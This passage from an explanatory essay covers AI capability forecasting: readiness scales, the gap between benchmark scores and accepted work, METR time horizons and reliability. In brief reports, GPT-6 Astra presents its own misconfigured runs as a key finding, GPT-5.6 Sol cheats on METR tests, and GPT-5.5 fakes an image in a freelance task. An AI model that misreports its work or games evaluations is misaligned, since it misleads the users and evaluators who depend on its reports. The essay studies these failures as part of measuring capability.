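The rating for driverless cars was questionable even when it appeared. The report says no commercial system of this type existed anywhere, but a page later it describes driverless taxis that Waymo, Google's sister company, had been running in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. Since the method rates the best team, that service should have raised the top of the range. Waymo has since expanded to several other American cities. Household robots have changed less, and machines that fold laundry or tidy rooms are still far rarer than robot vacuum cleaners.

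Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also proposed a rule for forecasting. If readiness falls sharply between one version of a technology and a slightly broader one, the broader version probably needs new fundamental research, but if readiness falls gently, it is probably closer. The rule worked for image generation, where readiness fell gently, and for household robots, where it fell sharply. It failed for translation and virtual assistants, where readiness also fell sharply, although the report did say that assistants might improve rapidly.

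A likely reason for the failures is that large language models improved many technologies at once, whereas the rule extrapolates each one separately. The report rated software that could watch a person do a task in any field and then repeat it reliably at 2, and forecast no breakthrough soon. People who want to automate a repetitive computer task can now often get much of the same benefit from a different technology, by describing the task to a language model that writes the program.

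The report also notes that large technology companies can turn a new technique into a working product in less than a year, and cites Google's use of the language model BERT in its search engine.

### One coding agent, two ratings

An AI coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and correct its own errors. Suppose a web company uses one to work on the code for its shopping site. Automated tests cover most of the code, an engineer reads each change before it goes live, and the company can reverse a bad change in minutes. Many firms already work this way, so in this environment the agent is at level 9.

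Now suppose a manufacturer of insulin pumps wants the same agent to write and install updates to the pumps' control software, with no engineer checking them. A bad update could kill a patient. If the agent has only been shown to solve full-scale programming problems in a laboratory, its rating for this use is level 4. It would reach level 5 after tests on the firm's own code with a simulated pump, and level 6 once a complete prototype could handle realistic updates in a close simulation. Level 7 would require a field trial, and level 8 would require regulatory approval.

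The same model is therefore at level 9 for one user and level 4 for another. Better models may shorten the laboratory stages for the pump manufacturer, but the field trial and the approval would still take time. Frequent new models could add work, because under the MLTRL rule on changes, a firm that replaced its model every few months would have to return to level 7 each time.

According to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, a test by the US government's standards institute brought the leading systems for facial recognition in crowded public places to level 7. Operators in Europe and the United States then needed official approval to go further, while police and transport authorities in parts of China, India and Uruguay were already using such systems at level 9. The difference was due more to law and public attitudes than to the technology.

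### Problems with using the scale

The levels are ranks, so the step from 3 to 4 may take a month and the step from 7 to 8 ten years. It is therefore meaningless to call a technology at level 6 two-thirds of the way to use. Researchers still do arithmetic with the levels. Dubos and colleagues, for example, gave each spacecraft a single level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounding down. That can be a reasonable shortcut within one agency, but it makes the result look more precise than the scale is. Organisations also adapt the definitions to their own products, as GAO's *Appendix VIII* notes, so level 6 at one may not match level 6 at another.

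A high level does not guarantee that anyone will adopt the technology. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes three aircraft technologies that reached level 6 but were never used on a new aircraft: grooved surfaces that reduce drag, coatings that repel insects, and active control of airflow. The ratings had left out questions such as how fast the grooves would wear and whether regulators would certify the airflow system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues likewise exclude cost, regulatory delay and public acceptance from their ratings. They also warn that when funders demand a high level, researchers may choose an easy, narrow version of a problem to reach it.

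The technology readiness scale works best when a known customer has a specific use in mind. Mankins calls it a "contact sport" because developers and users have to keep negotiating over what counts as ready. A spacecraft has a mission and a manager responsible for it. A general-purpose AI model has millions of users, many with purposes its developer never considered, and nobody negotiates on behalf of them all. The model can be rated for each use, but a single rating for the whole model would not be meaningful.

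The scale fits attackers worst, because they may accept a system that fails too often for any legitimate buyer. In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues assigned levels 5 to 7, the prototype stage, to software that animates photographs to match a person's speech. Yet the Shanghai tax fraudsters had already fooled an official identity check with simpler animated photographs that didn't have to match speech.

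Supporters of the scale can reply that these problems come from leaving out conditions that a proper rating must include. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say that machine translation has no level until someone specifies which version they mean. A proper rating of the 2011 face-swapping system would have had to state its filming conditions, which would have shown that it was not ready for ordinary footage.

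That reply is a convincing reason to use the scale to describe evidence, but it doesn't turn levels into dates. A forecaster can name the user and the environment, find the highest level that the evidence supports, and then estimate how long it would take to produce the evidence for the next level. The forecaster needs a separate estimate for malicious users, whose requirements differ. A fraudster, for example, can ignore the certificates and licences at level 8.

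## Why benchmark scores overstate useful work

Most public evidence about AI capabilities comes from benchmark scores, but an AI system with a high score can usually do less useful work than people would expect from the score. Researchers have measured this shortfall in programming and in several kinds of paid professional work. It varies widely in size and can shrink within months.

### What a score measures

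*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe intelligence or personality traits directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. Abilities such as "mathematical reasoning" in a language model also have to be inferred. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that users care less about any one mathematics benchmark than about whether a system can file their taxes or teach their children.

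Many benchmarks offer weak evidence of how well a model will do useful work. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match with a stored answer. Only 53% of the articles presenting the benchmarks gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam whose setters keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are banned. A good score on it therefore does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

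### How scores become inflated

Automatic grading is cheap and repeatable, but it rewards only what a computer can check. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard programming benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, and the grader runs tests based on the original human solution. These tests check whether the code works, but not whether another programmer could understand it.

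In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks of this kind from two large projects. The model's changes passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that the passing changes needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the whole job. The sample is tiny, but all four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and most lacked proper documentation.

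Benchmark tasks also tend to state the goal clearly and supply the files. Real work often starts with a vague request, and part of the job is to decide what would count as a good answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that called for judgment. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

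Leaked answers are a third source of inflation. Benchmark questions are often posted on public websites, and developers train models on text from those sites. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models by showing them only the identification code of a SWE-bench Verified problem and a few fragments of its description. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and on more than 18% it could recall parts of the solution or its tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that after answering one question from a public science test, the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next questions with the correct answers.

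These results show that models have seen the answers, but not how much this raises their scores. Even so, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of leakage, and Anthropic leaves out problems that its models appear to have memorised. The same paper compared models' passing solutions to its own newer tasks with the original human solutions, and found too little overlap for copying to explain the passes.

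Errors in a benchmark can also lower scores. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 failures by its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified and attributed 59% of them to faulty tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a later audit that repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in a harder benchmark.

Finally, a score from one workplace may not carry over to another, because benchmarks leave out much of the local context. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Such models are usually scored by how often they rank a patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital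 stays. At the alert setting they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Lobentanzer attributes the difference partly to choices the developer made in its own evaluation. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects this and 27 other cases from education, healthcare, software and law, though a collection of failures cannot show how often scores do carry over.

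### Code that passes the tests and fails review

The best measurement of what automatic grading misses comes from a study METR published in March 2026. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Five models had written the changes, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

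Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool, so a single correction would not have fit every project even within this one benchmark.

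Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the problem. A model can improve on these faults without its acceptance rate rising much. Claude 4 Opus's changes were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, reviewers criticized only the quality of Opus's code.

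The set-up was not quite realistic, because the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. METR counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. That assumption seems safe, since a check of failing changes for 27 problems found only one problem where valid work had failed the tests.

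Whether the gap is widening is much less clear, and METR calls the evidence for it weak. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero.

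METR also warns against reading the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Another way to measure usefulness is to time people at work with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 in a randomised trial, which Lobentanzer summarises. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

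Lobentanzer contrasts METR's study with an earlier trial in which freelancers built the same simple web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. The task was small and self-contained, much like a benchmark problem. METR's programmers worked in large codebases with high standards, and they spent more time checking and correcting the AI's code than it saved them.

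The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The plausible range ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the recruits, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

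The bigger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep people. Participants who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably say how long each task had taken.

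METR thinks programmers were probably getting a bigger speed-up by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The refusals show that programmers had come to value the tools, but they don't measure the time saved, since participants in the first trial had misjudged that by about 40 percentage points.

### Paid freelance and professional work

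Newer benchmarks use work that somebody has paid for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The index leaves out physical work and jobs that require talking to the client.

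When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. (The first figure published was 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test.)

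Better models account for only part of this sixfold rise. The original tests allowed up to $30 of computing per project, and the newer ones allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The testers also added a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work in response. It makes sense to count these changes in a forecast of usefulness, because a business can buy them too. But they also make the sixfold rise a poor guide to how much the next model alone will add.

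The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI. It tuned the AI judge to agree with people about older models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated their success rates, by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. To spot the fake, a judge had to open and inspect the 3D model, which the AI judge could not do reliably.

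OpenAI's benchmark of professional work gives a much rosier picture. *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, and scores a model by how often its work wins against a professional's. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9%, according to Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks claim to represent economically valuable work, but the freelance projects are longer on average and often call for video or three-dimensional design. (The testing firm Artificial Analysis now publishes GDPval results as ratings of models against each other, so its 2026 figures do not continue the series of win rates.)

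*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that even a high score on either benchmark would not show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Epoch came closer to a real job when it tested models on its own staff's work. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees, but Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task. In November 2026 Hong reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that the newest models still fell short of the employee standard.

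Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, drawing basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. A model that meets most of a task's requirements may save little labour, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. Once it meets nearly all the requirements, an organisation can hand the task over to it, so usefulness can rise suddenly after years of steady gains in the score.

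### Turning a score gap into a delay

Forecasters usually want to measure the gap in months or years rather than in points. One way to do this is to plot the benchmark score and the rate of useful success against time on the same graph. The vertical distance between the curves is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the delay before useful success reaches today's benchmark score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% on a programming benchmark, maintainers would accept 40% of its work, and both figures rise by 20 points a year. The acceptance rate then trails the benchmark score by the gap divided by the yearly gain, which is one year.

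The delay is longer if acceptance rises more slowly than the benchmark score. At 10 points a year, acceptance takes two years to reach 60%. The benchmark score reaches 80% in one year, but acceptance takes four, so the delay grows to three years. Dividing the gap by the benchmark's yearly gain would still give one year. The forecaster has to divide by the yearly gain in useful success, which often nobody has measured. METR's merge study could not establish whether the two rates differ.

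The method also fails if a curve levels off. If acceptance stalls at 55%, it never reaches 60%, so the delay has no end. When a benchmark score stalls because models have solved nearly all the tasks, the gap narrows even though useful work is improving no faster than before. Benchmarks often reach this point quickly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the best systems now solve almost all of its tasks.

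Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this shape to place models and benchmarks on one scale. In their formula,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Across 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had risen fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. They acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model's ability.

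If useful work is harder than the benchmark but follows an equally steep curve, it reaches any given score later than the benchmark does. The delay equals the difference in difficulty divided by the yearly gain in ability. With a difference of 1 unit and a gain of 0.5 units a year, the delay is always two years, but the gap in points between the two scores changes greatly over time, as the table shows for a steepness of 2.

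| Time | Benchmark score | Useful success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years before the benchmark score reaches 50% | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 1 year after | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 years after | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

Useful work was two years behind throughout, but a forecaster who saw only the gap might think it had fallen far behind and then caught up.

The choice of curve matters just as much when projecting a single score. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% after another 21 months, in early 2028, while an S-curve reaches it after about seven months, in early 2027. Both dates are very uncertain, because two points are too few to determine the shape of a curve and part of the rise came from bigger budgets and better tools.

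The calculation also assumes that users have to wait for better models. A software team may get acceptable work from today's model by reviewing its code and sending it back for correction, though this takes reviewers' time. The right curve for useful success also depends on the user. Many of the changes in METR's study failed on style and project standards, which would not matter to someone writing a program to break into a computer. For that user, the maintainers' acceptance rate would overstate the delay.

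## From one success to dependable performance

*Reliability* is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task under varied conditions. An AI system that has done a task once may succeed one time in ten or 999 times in a thousand, and improving from the first rate to the second can take years. One success in ten may be enough for someone who can easily try again, but a taxi company could not accept a crash on one trip in a thousand.

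### How errors compound

Long tasks have many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of a task with 20 steps that each work 95% of the time, so the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
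|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

To complete a 100-step task half the time, a system can fail on at most about 0.7% of its steps. To complete it 80% of the time, the limit is 0.22%, and to complete it 99% of the time, 0.01%. A developer who has shown a system completing the task half the time still has to cut its error rate about seventyfold to reach 99%.

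The formula holds only if any single error makes the whole task fail, so it is too pessimistic for systems that can notice and correct their mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and try again. If it fixes four out of five errors, a step that succeeded 95% of the time will succeed 99% of the time, and the success rate over 20 steps will rise from 36% to 82%. Better error correction can therefore make long tasks feasible quite suddenly.

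### How METR calculates time horizons

The steps in real work are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), when the best model's horizon was about an hour.

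METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the success rate from the human time. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

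where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/b).

A model with a two-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents typically finish several times faster than people, so the model itself usually works for much less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

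METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### The delay between 50% and 80%

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, the delay between them is

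delay = 3.6 months × log2(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. The table applies the formula to the most recent models for which METR's data file gives both horizons, using the figures Metavert recorded in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 9 months |
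| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 9 months |

About nine months after a model first completes tasks of a certain length half the time, a later model should complete them 80% of the time. The delay is closer to eleven months at the slower doubling time of 129 days that METR fitted to its older set of tasks.

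Both estimates depend on the ratio between the horizons staying constant. METR says that the two trends are very similar, but the ratio varies from model to model. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. If that pattern became normal, the delay would lengthen with each new model. But the horizon measurements are too uncertain for one pair of models to show such a trend. The plausible range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours.

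AI failures also do not behave like independent slips at a steady rate. If they did, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but all six measured ratios are higher. A likely reason is that some short tasks contain something the model cannot do at all, as seen in GPT-5's results.

Higher standards take much longer to meet. If the curve for Mythos Preview held up to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes, and the delay from 50% to 99% would be about 30 months. If failures were independent slips instead, the delay would be 22 months. Nobody has measured the curve near 99%, so these figures are useful mainly as a warning that the last few percentage points can take longer than all the progress from 50% to 80%.

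### Criticisms of the time horizon

Some critics doubt that multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming this. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for the table above, where every horizon is longer than 30 minutes.

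The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for the delay calculation, because an error that lengthens every task by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. The error would not cancel if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

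The strongest models are also too capable for the tests to measure well. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its older task set, in which only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the figures for how long they take people are mostly estimates.

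Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. R&D World reports that the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR left them out, the horizon was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

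The most important objection for deployment is that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are tidier than ordinary work. METR therefore added tasks that need judgment in its November update, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the models are improving at this too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

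*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. At one doubling every 3.6 months, those ratios imply a further delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that the real-world horizon is also growing more slowly, which would lengthen the delay. However, his comparison uses horizons inferred from a general index of AI ability, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible for anyone. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but METR's own results on less tidy work point in the same direction.

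### Driverless cars, 1995 to 2026

Driverless cars are the clearest AI example of a long delay between doing something once and doing it dependably. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, of Carnegie Mellon University, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the way, or all but about 52 of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves. Nobody could know in advance where a person would have to steer, so someone had to sit ready at the wheel for the entire trip.

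DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then held a series of races for driverless vehicles. In the first, in 2004, the best entrant covered about seven miles of a desert course more than 140 miles long. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. The 2007 race took place at a disused air force base in California, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon University's entry took first place.

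Each of these successes came in a single race on a closed course. Google, which hired several of the leading competitors, began its own project in 2009 and picked ten difficult 100-mile routes in California. By autumn 2010 its cars had driven every route without human intervention. The team could repeat a route until one run went perfectly, so the result showed that the cars could complete the routes but gave little indication of how often they would fail.

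Many forecasts made over the next decade assumed that little work remained. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for taxi services by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Ford closed its driverless car venture in 2022, and Tesla missed both of Musk's dates.

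Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. That was 25 years after the drive to San Diego and 13 years after the last DARPA race. Brin's forecast was too early by three years for those suburbs and by much more for most of the world. Waymo did not offer the public driverless rides on freeways until November 2025, even though the 1995 minivan had spent most of its journey on highways. Freeways are harder because a car at higher speed has less time to react and cannot safely stop when its software cannot work out what to do.

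According to *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), embodied AI systems can perform well in a demonstration and then struggle in service because changes in lighting, sensor position, maintenance or human behaviour expose weaknesses that did not appear during development. Rare situations matter more than common ones, because a car that handles routine driving but fails at unusual junctions may still be too dangerous to use.

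A company can also suffer setbacks after its launch. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck and dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

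By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It reported that in 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had been in about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have been. Waymo made this comparison itself, in places it chose to serve, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Deaths are harder to compare. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would need about 240 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Unusual situations still cause trouble, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

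The need for reliability explains only part of the 25 years. Few organisations spent much on the problem before the DARPA races, and sensors and computers had to become far better and cheaper. The 13 years from 2007 are a better measure of how long a well-funded effort took to turn a convincing demonstration into a dependable service, though they are a poor guide to software whose mistakes somebody can catch and undo.

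### Users who can try again

For a user who can retry cheaply and recognise a good result, the arithmetic of repeated attempts works in the opposite direction. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, and in 29 tries about 95% of the time. At 1% per attempt, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 tries. A success rate that would make a product unsellable can therefore be good enough for a fraudster or a hacker.

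The METR curve gives a rough idea of how far this separates users. For Mythos Preview, the 10% horizon is about 15 times as long as the 50% horizon, or roughly four doublings. Someone who can work with a 10% success rate could therefore use AI for a given task about 14 months before someone who needs 50%, and more than three and a half years before someone who needs 99%. These figures come from extending the curve well beyond the tasks METR tested, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

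Retrying helps much less when attempts fail for the same reason. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of tasks of about two hours, so ten tries would solve only about two thirds of them. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten tries would solve 99.9%. An attacker whose method fails against one company can sometimes use it successfully against another, but a business that needs a particular job done usually can't substitute a different one.

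Retrying is also less useful when failure exposes the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability q of ending the whole effort, because the victim notices or the police intervene. The chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and each failure carries a 20% chance of being stopped, the attacker succeeds at most 36% of the time, however many attempts are planned. If the chance of being stopped is 50%, that falls to 18%. Better detection can therefore help defenders a lot, even if they cannot make any single attempt less likely to work.

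Finally, the user has to be able to tell which attempt succeeded. If someone has ten candidate answers, one of them right, but can't check them and can use only one, the extra attempts haven't helped. An imperfect check also lets bad results through. If 10% of attempts are sound and another 5% only look sound, a third of the results that pass will be bad. In METR's merge study, for example, some code passed its tests but failed review.

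Software attackers can often make repeated attempts because they can test a method on a private copy of the program, where failures do little harm and nobody else sees them. Legitimate users can do the same when results are easy to check. If a computer verifies every step, a mathematician can let a model try a proof hundreds of times, so even a model that is wrong far more often than right can be useful.

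## Capabilities that exist before the public sees them

A benchmark score or a single success usually makes useful work look closer than it is. But a capability can also exist before anyone publishes a demonstration of it, perhaps because testers spent too little to bring it out sooner or because the developer kept the model to itself. In such cases, estimates based on the demonstration's date should be moved earlier.

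### What testers fail to bring out

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training people use to bring out what a model can do. When testers use too little of it, the model scores below its real ability, and the difference is the elicitation shortfall. Project Naptime revealed a large shortfall in GPT-4 Turbo by giving the model better tools.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or picking the best of many draft answers, and made an early estimate of how much they help. Points on different benchmarks are not comparable, so they measured each gain by how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small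 model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computing power in training, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If developers raise training compute fourfold a year, roughly the pace at the time, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of compute growth. This conversion overstates the techniques' value, because many of them help with a narrow range of tasks, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results and had limited confidence in each figure.

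More recent measurements concern how much computing a model can use during the test. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number a model can use on each task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the cap on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this lifted the 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14.

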